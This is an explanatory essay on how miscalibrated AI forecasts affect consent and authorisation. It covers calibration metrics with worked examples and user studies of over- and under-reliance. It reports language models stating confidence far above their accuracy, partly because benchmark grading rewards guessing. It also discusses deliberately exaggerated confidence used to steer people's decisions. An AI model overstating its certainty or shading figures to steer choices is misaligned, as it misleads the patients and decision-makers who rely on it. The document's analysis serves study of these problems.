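# How miscalibrated AI predictions affect human consent in high-stakes decisions

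## Consent, forecasts and calibration

An AI system is miscalibrated when the probabilities it gives its forecasts differ systematically from how often those forecasts come true. If 70% of a group of patients recover from surgery, a risk calculator that gave each of them a 90% chance of recovery is miscalibrated, and so is one that gave them 50%. Forecasts here include judgments about the present, such as diagnoses, and predictions stated without a number, such as a chatbot's flat assertion that a lawsuit will succeed.

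Patients weigh such forecasts before agreeing to an operation, and litigants weigh them before settling a case. Judges consult them before detaining a defendant, doctors before ending a treatment, and engineers before releasing new software. Whether a wrong forecast changes the decision depends partly on the size of the error and partly on what else the person deciding knows and how sure they need to be.

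### Consent and authorisation

Consent is a person's agreement to something that affects their own body, rights or interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives it a fixed structure, in which one person agrees to let another do a particular thing to them, under a certain description of that thing. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes its effect as a release from duty. A surgeon has a duty not to cut into other people, and a patient's agreement lifts that duty for one operation. The release holds only if the patient has the capacity to decide, chooses voluntarily and has adequate information. If the patient lacks capacity, clinicians follow an advance directive or a proxy decides for the patient.

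Authorisation is a decision by a responsible person, such as a judge, a clinician or an engineer, to let an action go ahead. It doesn't require the consent of the people affected. A judge can detain a defendant who hasn't agreed to it, and an engineer can change a program without asking its users. (Bioethicists also describe a patient's informed consent as an "autonomous authorization", which can cause confusion.) Many hospital decisions need both authorisation and consent. A surgeon judges an operation worth offering, the patient agrees to have it, and the same risk estimate may inform both decisions.

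Information is adequate for consent if it covers what the person consenting needs to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three legal standards for disclosure: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what this patient would find pertinent given her own idea of a good life. The chance of success is plainly pertinent under both patient-based standards; lawyers call this question materiality. An official who authorises something, by contrast, answers to other people. A statute, guideline or company policy often sets how much risk is tolerable, and the official uses the same tool in many cases, so the tool's record across those cases bears directly on whether it was reasonable to rely on it.

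A doctor who lies about the odds violates the requirement of informed consent. Whether a doctor who honestly passes on a wrong forecast also violates it depends on what consent is for. If consent exists to secure the patient's self-government, a false belief about the odds damages it however the belief arose. Some philosophers hold that consent is valid as long as the professional avoided fraud, treated the patient fairly and gave her a real opportunity to choose. On that view, an honestly reported forecast would probably suffice, though fairness might include checking whether the tool's past probabilities had matched outcomes. Ethicists also generally accept that a patient can consent to a treatment with undiscovered side effects. An overconfident forecast is arguably worse, because it gives the patient a false figure rather than leaving a gap in her knowledge.

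A patient's refusal prevents an operation even when it rests on a misleading prediction, though consent given on the same basis may not authorize one. Suppose a tool understates the chance of success and a patient turns down an operation she would otherwise have wanted. Her refusal is as badly informed as consent given after a misleading prediction, but medical practice still forbids doctors to operate on her by force.

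### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that turn out right. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases by risk. A forecaster with good discrimination gives higher estimates to people who go on to have a heart attack than to people who do not. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 80% of the events given an 80% probability happen.

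A system can be well calibrated but bad at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, or the reverse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers are right. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case, a model whose average forecast of solving an open conjecture was 61.7% but whose success rate was 10.3%, although it tended to give higher odds to the conjectures it did solve.

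The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened received a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the order matters, raising every probability by the same amount does not change the AUROC. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, five models for deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein) had nearly equal AUROCs, between 0.81 and 0.84, yet one overestimated the risk in part of its range and another underestimated it.

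For calibration, the most common measure is the expected calibration error. The analyst sorts N forecasts into M bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share that came true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of forecasts in bin m, acc is the share that came true and conf is the average stated probability. Take a system that makes 100 forecasts. It gives 60 of them a probability of 90%, and 70% of those come true. It gives the other 40 a probability of 60%, and 55% of those come true. Then

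$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.70 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.55 - 0.60| = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14$$

The stated probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by an average of 14 percentage points. This measure ignores direction, so the analyst has to check separately whether the system errs high or low. In this example, both bins err high. The average stated probability is 78%, but only 64% of the forecasts come true, so the system is overconfident.

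The Brier score works on single forecasts and needs no bins. With p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, it is the mean squared error:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. In the example, each 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it fails, while each 60% forecast scores 0.16 or 0.36. The average over all 100 forecasts is 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. If the system had given the calibrated figures of 70% and 55%, its score would have dropped to 0.225. Its AUROC would have stayed at about 0.58, because the order of the cases would not have changed.

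The two measures can disagree, which matters to anyone relying on a vendor's claim of good calibration. A system that gave 64% to all 100 cases would have an expected calibration error of zero but would give no one information specific to their own case. The Brier score penalises this because, as Li, Li and Cong (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, it equals reliability (the squared calibration gap) minus resolution (how well the forecasts separate groups with different outcome rates) plus the uncertainty in the outcomes. For the worked example, the sum is 0.025 − 0.0054 + 0.2304 = 0.25. They also compared six language models with a forecaster that always states the overall frequency. On resolved prediction-market questions, that forecaster scored about 0.216. Four Claude models, which saw only the question and could not search for news, scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a small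 but real improvement.

The fact that an uninformative system can have low calibration error matters in practice. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that adjusting a single parameter removed most of the calibration error in two overconfident models, but concludes that low error does not show that a model's confidence is useful. Calibration is often easy to repair, but rescaling is not enough when a model's confidence does not distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

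### Single failures and subgroups

A forecast of 90% allows for failure one time in ten. If a perfectly calibrated system makes ten independent forecasts at 90%, there is about a 65% chance that at least one fails. So a patient who was given a 90% chance of a good outcome and did badly has learned very little about whether the 90% figure was wrong. To judge that, she needs the tool's record on many similar patients.

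Simple arithmetic shows roughly how many forecasts are needed to detect miscalibration. Suppose a system makes ten forecasts at 90% and seven come true. A calibrated system would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time, so ten cases leave room for doubt. If 42 of 60 come true, the success rate is still 70%, but a calibrated system would do that badly or worse only about once in 70,000 attempts. Drawing a precise calibration curve across the whole range of risk requires even more cases. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients who had the event and 200 who did not.

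A tool can be well calibrated on average but miscalibrated for particular groups. For example, it might give each of 200 patients an 80% chance of recovery. If 95 of the 100 younger patients and 65 of the 100 older patients recover, the overall recovery rate is 80% and the calibration error is zero. But the forecast was 15 percentage points too high for the older patients and 15 points too low for the younger ones.

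Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, but they were overconfident on logic problems. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Someone who subtracted nine points from every stated confidence to correct for the average gap would still trust the models far too much on hard questions and too little on easy ones.

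No developer can remove the problem completely. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four grades of calibration, from a correct overall average up to correct probabilities for every possible combination of patient characteristics, and call the last "utopic". It is more realistic to demand that someone has checked calibration in the groups to which the person deciding belongs.

### When an error changes a decision

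A forecast can be badly wrong without changing a patient's decision. Suppose a tool gives an operation a 90% chance of success when the true figure is 70%. A patient who requires at least an 80% chance agrees to the operation, but would have declined if given the correct figure. Another patient, who requires only 60%, would have agreed either way. The same 20-point error changes only the first patient's decision because her threshold lies between the forecast and the true figure. Underconfidence can also change her decision. If the tool gave 70% when the true figure was 90%, she would refuse an operation that met her own standard.

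In authorisation the threshold is often a published rule, which makes the effect of miscalibration easy to count. Van Calster and colleagues describe two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease, QRISK2 and a version of the older Framingham model. The two discriminated almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. QRISK2 was well calibrated in a validation study of two million patients, but the Framingham model overestimated risk. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206. Overestimation put the additional 96 men above the cut-off. Men whose risk is far above or below it would get the same recommendation from either model.

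The test for a changed decision follows from this. It compares what the person decided with the forecast they received, what they would have decided with no forecast, and what they would have decided with a correct one. If the actual decision differs from either of the other two, the forecast changed it. For a patient who accepted an operation after a forecast of 90%, when the correct figure was 70%, there are four possibilities:

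| With the 90% forecast | With no forecast | With a correct 70% forecast | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | The wrong forecast produced the acceptance |
| Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | She was inclined to accept, and a correct forecast would have stopped her |
| Accepts | Refuses | Accepts | The forecast persuaded her, but its error made no difference |
| Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | The forecast changed nothing |

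Comparing decisions made with the forecast to decisions made without one measures the tool's influence, while comparing them to decisions made with a correct forecast measures the influence of the error. The first comparison matters most to people judging whether a hospital should have bought the software. A patient who complains that she was misled has to show that the error influenced her decision, which resembles what lawyers call decision causation.

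In the comparison with a correct forecast, "correct" means the probability that a calibrated forecaster would have given with the information available at the time. If a patient dies after an operation with a 70% chance of survival, the correct forecast was still 70%. There may be no single correct number, however. The thrombosis models with near-equal AUROCs gave the same individuals different risks, and two well-calibrated models can do the same if they use different information. The exact figure is unimportant if all the defensible estimates fall on the same side of the person's threshold. The comparison with no forecast also needs to specify what the patient would have had instead. Without a risk calculator, she would normally have had her surgeon's own estimate, which may have been no better.

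Experimenters can observe how people decide without an AI's prediction or with a well-calibrated one, whereas a court or an ethicist has to reconstruct this. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had people solve puzzles alone, then showed them a simulated AI system's answer and let them revise, recording both the unaided and the final decision. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept the AI's accuracy at 70% and gave separate groups average confidence scores of 60%, 70% or 80%. This design compares decisions made with scores that misstated the AI's accuracy to decisions made with scores that matched it, but because it compares groups, it cannot identify which individuals would have decided differently.

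People may not treat a forecast as one piece of evidence and act on the total, as the threshold account assumes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. A radiologist shows this bias if she sees a clear fracture on the film but drops the finding because the software reports none. Over-reliance is broader and covers every case of following wrong AI advice. A patient with no medical training and no second opinion who trusts a wrong 90% forecast over-relies on it, but she does not show automation bias because she has no contrary evidence to discount. Under-reliance is the opposite, the rejection of correct advice, and Fregosi and colleagues call the tendency behind it conservatism bias. This tendency can also keep errors from affecting a decision. A judge who ignores a risk score altogether is unaffected by its miscalibration, but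 also loses any accurate information it provides.

### Why AI systems become overconfident

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of language models' overconfidence to how developers train and grade them. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who tune their models to these tests are selecting for guessing. Human ratings also encourage overconfidence, because the people who score answers during later training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this later training, which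 worsens their calibration even when it improves their accuracy. They found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families.

Clinical and administrative risk models usually become miscalibrated for a different reason, which is that the people they are used on differ from the people in the development data. A model built in a university hospital, where a disease is common, will tend to overestimate risk in a regional hospital where it is rarer. Populations also change over time. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of fertility treatment, where European clinics now transfer fewer embryos at a time and freeze more, so the success rates behind an older model may no longer hold. Overfitting also causes miscalibration. A model too complex for its data treats noise as signal, so its high estimates for new patients are too high and its low ones too low.

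The problem persists in recent language models, though its extent varies considerably. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, most of them since replaced by newer versions, on 200 four-option questions. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% earns a Brier score of 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, and five of the 15 did worse than random guessing.

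A more recent test, reported in *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026), is closer to medical decisions. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 1,373 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination and asked for a probability with each answer. The average probability was 97.3%, but 82.7% of the answers were correct, which gives a calibration error of 0.146, close to that of the worked example above. Of the 237 wrong answers, 180 had a probability of at least 90%. On 915 difficult diagnostic cases, the model's calibration error was smaller, at 0.084. The researchers also tested Jev, a model trained by its developer to give calibrated probabilities. Jev's calibration error on the examination questions was 0.063, but it answered only 74.8% of them correctly. Among roughly the most confident half of each model's answers, GPT-6 Sol was at least as accurate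 as Jev. The two independent researchers ran the study once on each benchmark and describe the results as preliminary. Examination questions are also more clearly defined than real patients' cases.

The effect of such numbers on a decision again depends on the person's threshold. When GPT-6 Sol gave an examination answer a probability of 90% or more, it was right 85.9% of the time. Someone who needed to be 80% sure could have accepted those answers as a group without being harmed by the overconfidence, but someone who needed to be 90% sure would have been misled. Answers with a probability between 80% and 90% were right only 41.1% of the time. That figure is imprecise because fewer than a hundred answers had a probability below 90%, but it is far below the accuracy of at least 80% that a person with an 80% threshold would have expected.

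## Experiments that misstate the AI's confidence

In the experiment that compared AI confidence scores of 60%, 70% and 80%, participants looked at photographs and guessed whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI's suggestion, with its confidence shown as a percentage and a coloured bar, and could keep their first answer or change it. People working alone got 65.1% of the photographs right. The researchers had scripted the AI's suggestions, 30% of which were wrong. This is a form of error injection, in which researchers deliberately show some participants wrong AI advice to see who follows it.

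The first round had 126 participants, 42 for each level of confidence. They practised on ten photographs and then answered 30 more, without learning whether they or the AI had been right. Participants more often switched to wrong suggestions when the score overstated the AI's real accuracy, and more often rejected correct ones when the score understated it. An error of ten points in either direction was enough to reduce how much the AI's suggestions improved participants' accuracy.

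Participants had trouble noticing that the scores were off. Without the right answers, they could judge the AI only by how often it agreed with them. Even someone who recognised every city would have struggled to tell, because an AI that is right 80% of the time will, by chance, get seven or fewer of ten photographs right about a third of the time. Over all 40 photographs, it would still get 28 or fewer right about 9% of the time.

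### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer. Someone who disagrees with the AI on 20 photographs and switches on 8 has a switch rate of 40%. The rate doesn't separate good switches from bad ones, so a person who always defers scores 100% even if the advice is poor.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice. It expresses how far a person moved towards the advice as a fraction of the distance they could have moved:

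$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a patient thinks an operation has a 40% chance of success, hears a forecast of 90% and revises her estimate to 70%. She has moved 30 of a possible 50 points, so she gave the forecast a weight of 0.6. If she had heard the correct forecast, 70%, and given it the same weight, she would have ended at 58%. The 20-point error in the forecast therefore raised her estimate by 12 points. If she agrees to surgery only when she puts the chance of success at 65% or more, the error led her to consent when she would otherwise have refused.

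Whether a person should have changed their answer depends on whether they or the AI was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong.

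Suppose a participant answers 100 questions. On 30 of them, her first answer is wrong and the advice is correct. She switches on 21, so her relative AI reliance is 70% and her under-reliance rate is 30%. On another 15, her first answer is right and the advice is wrong. She keeps her answer on nine, so her relative self-reliance is 60% and her over-reliance rate is 40%. By switching, she corrects 21 answers and spoils six, a net gain of 15 percentage points. The advice helps her despite her higher rate of over-reliance, because she has twice as many wrong answers to correct as right answers to lose.

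### Confidence that points the wrong way

Fregosi and colleagues used a harsher manipulation than the city experiment and found larger effects. Each of their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers, first alone and then with AI advice labeled as high, medium or low confidence. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26% of the puzzles. The AI's scripted advice was right on half. The label fitted the advice on eight puzzles (high confidence when the advice was right, low when it was wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on the other five. Advice with a fitting label raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, while advice with a reversed label raised it by two.

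The researchers also reported the odds that a participant who disagreed with the AI's verdict in a particular way would end up wrong. If these are simple odds, they convert to the following shares:

| First answer | AI's advice | Stated confidence | Reported odds of ending wrong | Approximate share ending wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Low | 0.14 | 12% |
| Right | Wrong | High | 0.46 | 32% |
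| Wrong | Right | High | 0.54 | 35% |
| Wrong | Right | Low | 6.29 | 86% |

When the AI expressed high confidence in a wrong answer, the share of participants who gave up a right one more than doubled. Low confidence in a right answer did more harm, because participants who had started out wrong then kept their answer about six times in seven, and the puzzles were so hard that most initial answers were wrong. Over-reliance would do more harm among people who are usually right on their own, such as experienced clinicians working on routine cases.

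The gap between 20 points and two probably overstates the effect of ordinary overconfidence. Adding ten points to every score keeps the answers in the same order, whereas the reversed labels inverted that order. Across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label fitted the advice only eight times, barely better than chance. The experiment therefore tests discrimination as much as calibration. Its results apply better to models that are as confident in their wrong answers as in their correct ones than to models whose scores are all somewhat too high.

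Participants also rated the usefulness of each piece of advice on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Advice with a fitting label averaged 2.21 and advice with a reversed label 2.09. Ratings varied far more with the confidence of the advice than with whether that confidence was deserved, so a hospital that surveyed its staff about such a tool would learn little about its calibration.

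### Resistance to confident advice

Confident AI advice can push people away from the forecast as well as towards it, as Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. They asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines were true. Each participant read ten accounts, along with verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. The verdicts appeared on a 100-point scale from lie to truth, and participants marked their own judgments on the same scale.

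Participants' judgments moved further from the 89% system's verdicts when it was more confident, although the researchers had expected people to follow it more closely. When either system judged an account to be a lie, participants placed it on average 19 points closer to the truthful end. When the verdict was "truthful", they placed it about five points closer to the lying end. Higher AI confidence widened these gaps, especially for accusations.

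Part of this growth may come from the scale. Someone who ignored the AI and marked every account at 55 would be ten points from a hesitant accusation at 45 and 50 points from a confident one at 5, so a large distance from an extreme verdict doesn't prove that the AI's confidence put anyone off. A general tendency to believe people would also produce a larger distance from accusations than from verdicts of truthfulness.

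Participants who saw the 89% system's verdicts separated true from false accounts with an AUROC of 0.76, while the system alone scored 0.90. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people had reversed many of the system's verdicts, not just softened them. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to deviate more from its verdicts. The researchers also suggest that people hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation has social consequences. If so, participants demanded more certainty before accepting a verdict of lying than before accepting one of truthfulness.

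Resistance to the 54% system was more sensible. The researchers assigned confidence levels at random, so even its very confident verdicts were right only slightly more often than chance. Participants knew its overall accuracy and had good reason to discount those verdicts. The 89% system's hesitant verdicts were as reliable as its confident ones, but participants had no way to know this. Because stated confidence was unrelated to accuracy within each system, participants' resistance to it doesn't show how they would treat a well-calibrated lie detector.

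Fregosi and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou which suggests that deliberately exaggerated confidence can sometimes improve people's decisions. For example, a patient could think an operation has a 40% chance of success and move halfway toward any forecast she is given, a weight of advice of 0.5. A correct forecast of 80% would raise her estimate to 60%. If she requires at least 65%, she would refuse the operation even though its true chance of success meets her standard. An exaggerated forecast of 100% would raise her estimate to 70%, and she would agree.

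This is a real problem for the view that calibrated scores always serve people best. But the exaggeration works only if its designer knows how much each person discounts the forecast, and the same display would mislead a patient who took it at face value. A patient's doubts might also rest on information the tool lacks, such as an illness missing from her records. Even when the result is good, she has consented based on a false description of the odds, which is a serious objection if the purpose of consent is to let her decide for herself. The objection is weaker when an engineer adjusts a display for trained colleagues who know about the adjustment and are responsible for the results.

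### Good advice left unused

People can also be much less accurate than the AI advising them when nobody has distorted its confidence. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people infer the missing panel in visual puzzles. Participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer, although they were shown that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Seeing an explanation of the AI's answer next raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy was little changed at 48.8%.

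The 76% was an approximate historical figure, so it may not describe the AI's accuracy on the puzzles these people saw. In a second experiment, the researchers picked puzzles so that the AI was right on exactly six of ten. Twenty people without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Four groups of 20 with AI support solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, close to the AI's 60%. Most of the apparent shortfall disappeared once the comparison used the AI's accuracy on the same puzzles.

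A third experiment with 80 people used logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten, and its answers came from ChatGPT-5. Participants who saw only its answer scored 48.5%. Those who also saw a written explanation from the model scored 72.5%, which beat the AI itself. Both figures follow from how people treated right and wrong answers. The first group agreed with 62.5% of the AI's right answers and found the correct solution to 27.5% of the questions it got wrong:

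$$0.6 \times 62.5\% + 0.4 \times 27.5\% = 48.5\%$$

The corresponding figures for the group with explanations were 89.2% and 47.5%. The explanations apparently helped readers check the reasoning as well as accept it. Participants who saw the model's probabilities instead of explanations scored 47.0%, no better than those who saw only the answer.

On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's errors (37.5%) than people who saw written explanations (16.2%), the reverse of the pattern on the other task. With 20 people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. But together, the two tasks don't support the idea that a probability always helps people decide when to follow an AI. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's technical reasoning may have little except the number to go on, whereas a lawyer can check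 the steps in a chatbot's argument.

### The person's own confidence

How far people move towards a forecast depends partly on how sure they were beforehand. In the first of the puzzle experiments by Cohen and colleagues, each additional point of initial confidence on the five-point scale reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. If someone at three points had an even chance of switching, someone at four points would switch about 37% of the time and someone at five about 25%. This protects people from wrong advice only if they tend to be more confident when their own answers are right.

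*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which users' confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. An overconfident forecast can therefore affect a decision by changing both what a person believes and how sure they are of it. If a doctor shows a patient such a forecast and then asks whether she is certain about surgery, her answer partly reflects the forecast, so the doctor would learn more by asking before showing it. Exercises that help people judge their own accuracy can improve the decisions they make with an AI and, in some respects, how sensibly they rely on it.

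### Warnings about miscalibration

People rarely notice that a confidence score is wrong, so the second round of the city experiment, with another 126 people, tried telling them. Before practising, each participant read that the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, with a numerical example. They learned the right answer after each of the ten practice photographs, and then how accurate they and the AI had been overall. They answered the remaining 30 photographs without feedback, as in the first round.

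Most participants could now tell when the AI was miscalibrated, but the results still favoured the group whose scores were accurate:

| AI's confidence score | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Switch rate | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low (average 60%) | 7.0 | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% |
| Correct (average 70%) | 12.5 | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% |
| Too high (average 80%) | 8.0 | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% |

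The under-reliance rates seem to count every correct suggestion that didn't lead a participant to switch answers, including those that matched the participant's first answer, which would explain why the rates look alarming. They are useful for comparing the groups, but they don't mean that people rejected four out of five correct suggestions.

Among participants who had the overconfident AI, those who were warned followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who were not, but they also passed up more correct ones. Their under-reliance rate was 80.4%, compared with 73.2% for unwarned participants. The warning did not significantly change the gain in accuracy. For the underconfident AI, the warning had no significant effect on switching, either kind of error, or accuracy.

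The warnings lowered trust in the AI's suggestions as well as its scores. Participants who knew that their AI was miscalibrated trusted its suggestions less than the well-calibrated group did, although every AI was right 70% of the time. For the overconfident AI, the wording of the warning may partly explain this. Its example described a system that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was ten. A participant who subtracted 20 points from the average score of 80% would have estimated the AI's accuracy at 60%, below the 65% that people achieved alone, and would have had reason to ignore it. Subtracting the correct ten points would have given 70%, slightly better than people achieved alone.

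That explanation doesn't account for the results with the underconfident AI. Participants who used it had read that such a system might state 70% confidence and be right 90% of the time. That is a reason to rely on it more, but they trusted it less than people whose AI had accurate confidence scores. They seem to have treated badly stated probabilities as a sign of a bad system. The researchers similarly suggest that people read overconfidence as arrogance and low confidence as a lack of skill, much as they would in a colleague.

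A patient who is told that a risk calculator "tends to overestimate" has to guess how much to adjust its forecasts. It would be more useful to tell her that of every 100 patients given a 90% chance of recovery, 70 recovered. Participants in the city experiment knew how many practice photographs the AI had got right, but they still had to adjust each new score themselves. Nobody tested whether they would have done better with scores the researchers had already corrected. Verbal expressions of doubt can reduce over-reliance on language models, though some phrases work better than others.

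### Learning from feedback

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that people given more practice could learn to correct a miscalibrated score. Its 200 participants each completed 50 trials, in which coloured dots moved on a screen for one second. An AI said which colour had the most dots and gave its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right, then immediately learned the answer. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue, and the AI was right half the time.

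With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with undistorted confidence scores (86%) or underconfident ones (88%). They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. A fourth group saw reversed scores, in which higher confidence meant the AI was less likely to be right. That group's accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members still hadn't learned the pattern by the last 20 trials, compared to fewer than 15% in the other groups.

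To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a model of how people translate the AI's stated confidence c into the accuracy v that they expect:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. At the start, the average b was 0.60, so participants tended to trust the AI more than its scores warranted, treating a stated 50% as if it were about 65%.

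In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the 50 trials, and w rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. With these averages, the formula implies that participants at first expected the AI to be right whenever its confidence exceeded about 25%, and by the end only when it exceeded about 66%. The best cut-off for this AI was about 75%, so the average participant had corrected most of the overconfidence.

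After each trial, the model adjusts b by the difference between what happened and what the participant expected, multiplied by a learning rate. Suppose the overconfident AI states 90% in an early trial and is wrong. An average participant gave it about an 86% chance of being right, and the learning rate for wrong answers in this group was 0.46, so b drops by 0.46 × 0.86, or about 0.40. This mistake lowers the accuracy that the participant expects at a stated 50% from about 65% to about 56%. The learning rate for correct answers was lower, at 0.29, so participants lost trust in this AI more easily than they regained it.

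The conditions were unusually favourable to learning. The scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have correctly judged whether an answer was right 97% of the time. GPT-6 Sol, by contrast, was highly confident in most of its wrong answers to medical examination questions. Users of such a model can learn to discount its high scores, but practice won't teach them which high-confidence answers are wrong. Li and Steyvers also note that their participants had instant feedback, couldn't form an independent opinion and were tested in only one short session.

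Patients rarely get feedback of this kind. A surgeon who uses a risk calculator for several hundred operations might learn that its high estimates are too high, but a patient usually decides once, and the surgeon's experience can protect her only if the surgeon passes it on. That experience covers only patients who accepted surgery, because nobody learns how the operation would have gone for those who refused. It may also stop being accurate when the developer updates the tool.

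### From laboratory tasks to serious decisions

The stakes were low in all of these experiments. The dot task paid one cent for each correct judgment, and the lie-detection task offered no reward for accuracy. The researchers behind the city experiment warn that people may be more cautious in medicine or military work. Higher stakes could weaken a forecast's influence by giving people a reason to seek a second opinion, or strengthen it if the decision is urgent or the person deciding knows too little to check the advice. Small payments for accuracy did not resolve this question, since participants in the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues received them and still made limited use of the AI.

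The finding that stated confidence affects decisions, and that people have difficulty detecting when it is wrong, seems most likely to carry over to other settings. It appeared in both the photograph and the logic-puzzle experiments, which used different kinds of scores. The size of the effect is much less certain, and even its direction can change with the task. People followed high confidence when they solved puzzles but moved away from it when an AI accused someone of lying. So we can't assume that a percentage from the city experiment also applies to a judge or a patient who receives an overconfident forecast.

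Getting an answer wrong also differs from making a decision one would otherwise not have made. Each photograph showed one city, and every participant wanted to name it correctly, so switching to a wrong answer was a loss for anyone. Whether a false prediction of 90% changes a patient's decision also depends on the minimum chance of success she would accept, and none of these experiments measured a comparable threshold.

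To repeat the city experiment with patients about to have an operation, researchers would have to knowingly give some of them a false forecast. No ethics committee should approve that, so researchers have to rely on invented cases or on unintentional errors by hospitals, courts and companies.

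## Physicians given wrong AI advice

Researchers can safely give physicians deliberately wrong AI advice when the patients are invented or their cases are closed. In most of these experiments, physicians are much less accurate when the advice is wrong. How much of that loss researchers can attribute to the advice depends on which comparison they made.

### Choosing a comparison

An experimenter can compare physicians who receive wrong advice with physicians who receive correct advice, or with physicians who receive none. If a is the share of correct decisions, the comparisons fit together like this:

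$$a_{\text{correct}} - a_{\text{wrong}} = (a_{\text{correct}} - a_{\text{none}}) + (a_{\text{none}} - a_{\text{wrong}})$$

The difference in accuracy between physicians given correct advice and those given wrong advice is the gain from correct advice plus the loss from wrong advice. Suppose physicians are right 85% of the time with correct advice and 55% of the time with wrong advice. If they would be right 80% of the time without advice, wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 25 points and correct advice raises it by five. If they would be right only 60% of the time without advice, wrong advice lowers their accuracy by five points and correct advice raises it by 25. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases without a group that receives no advice.

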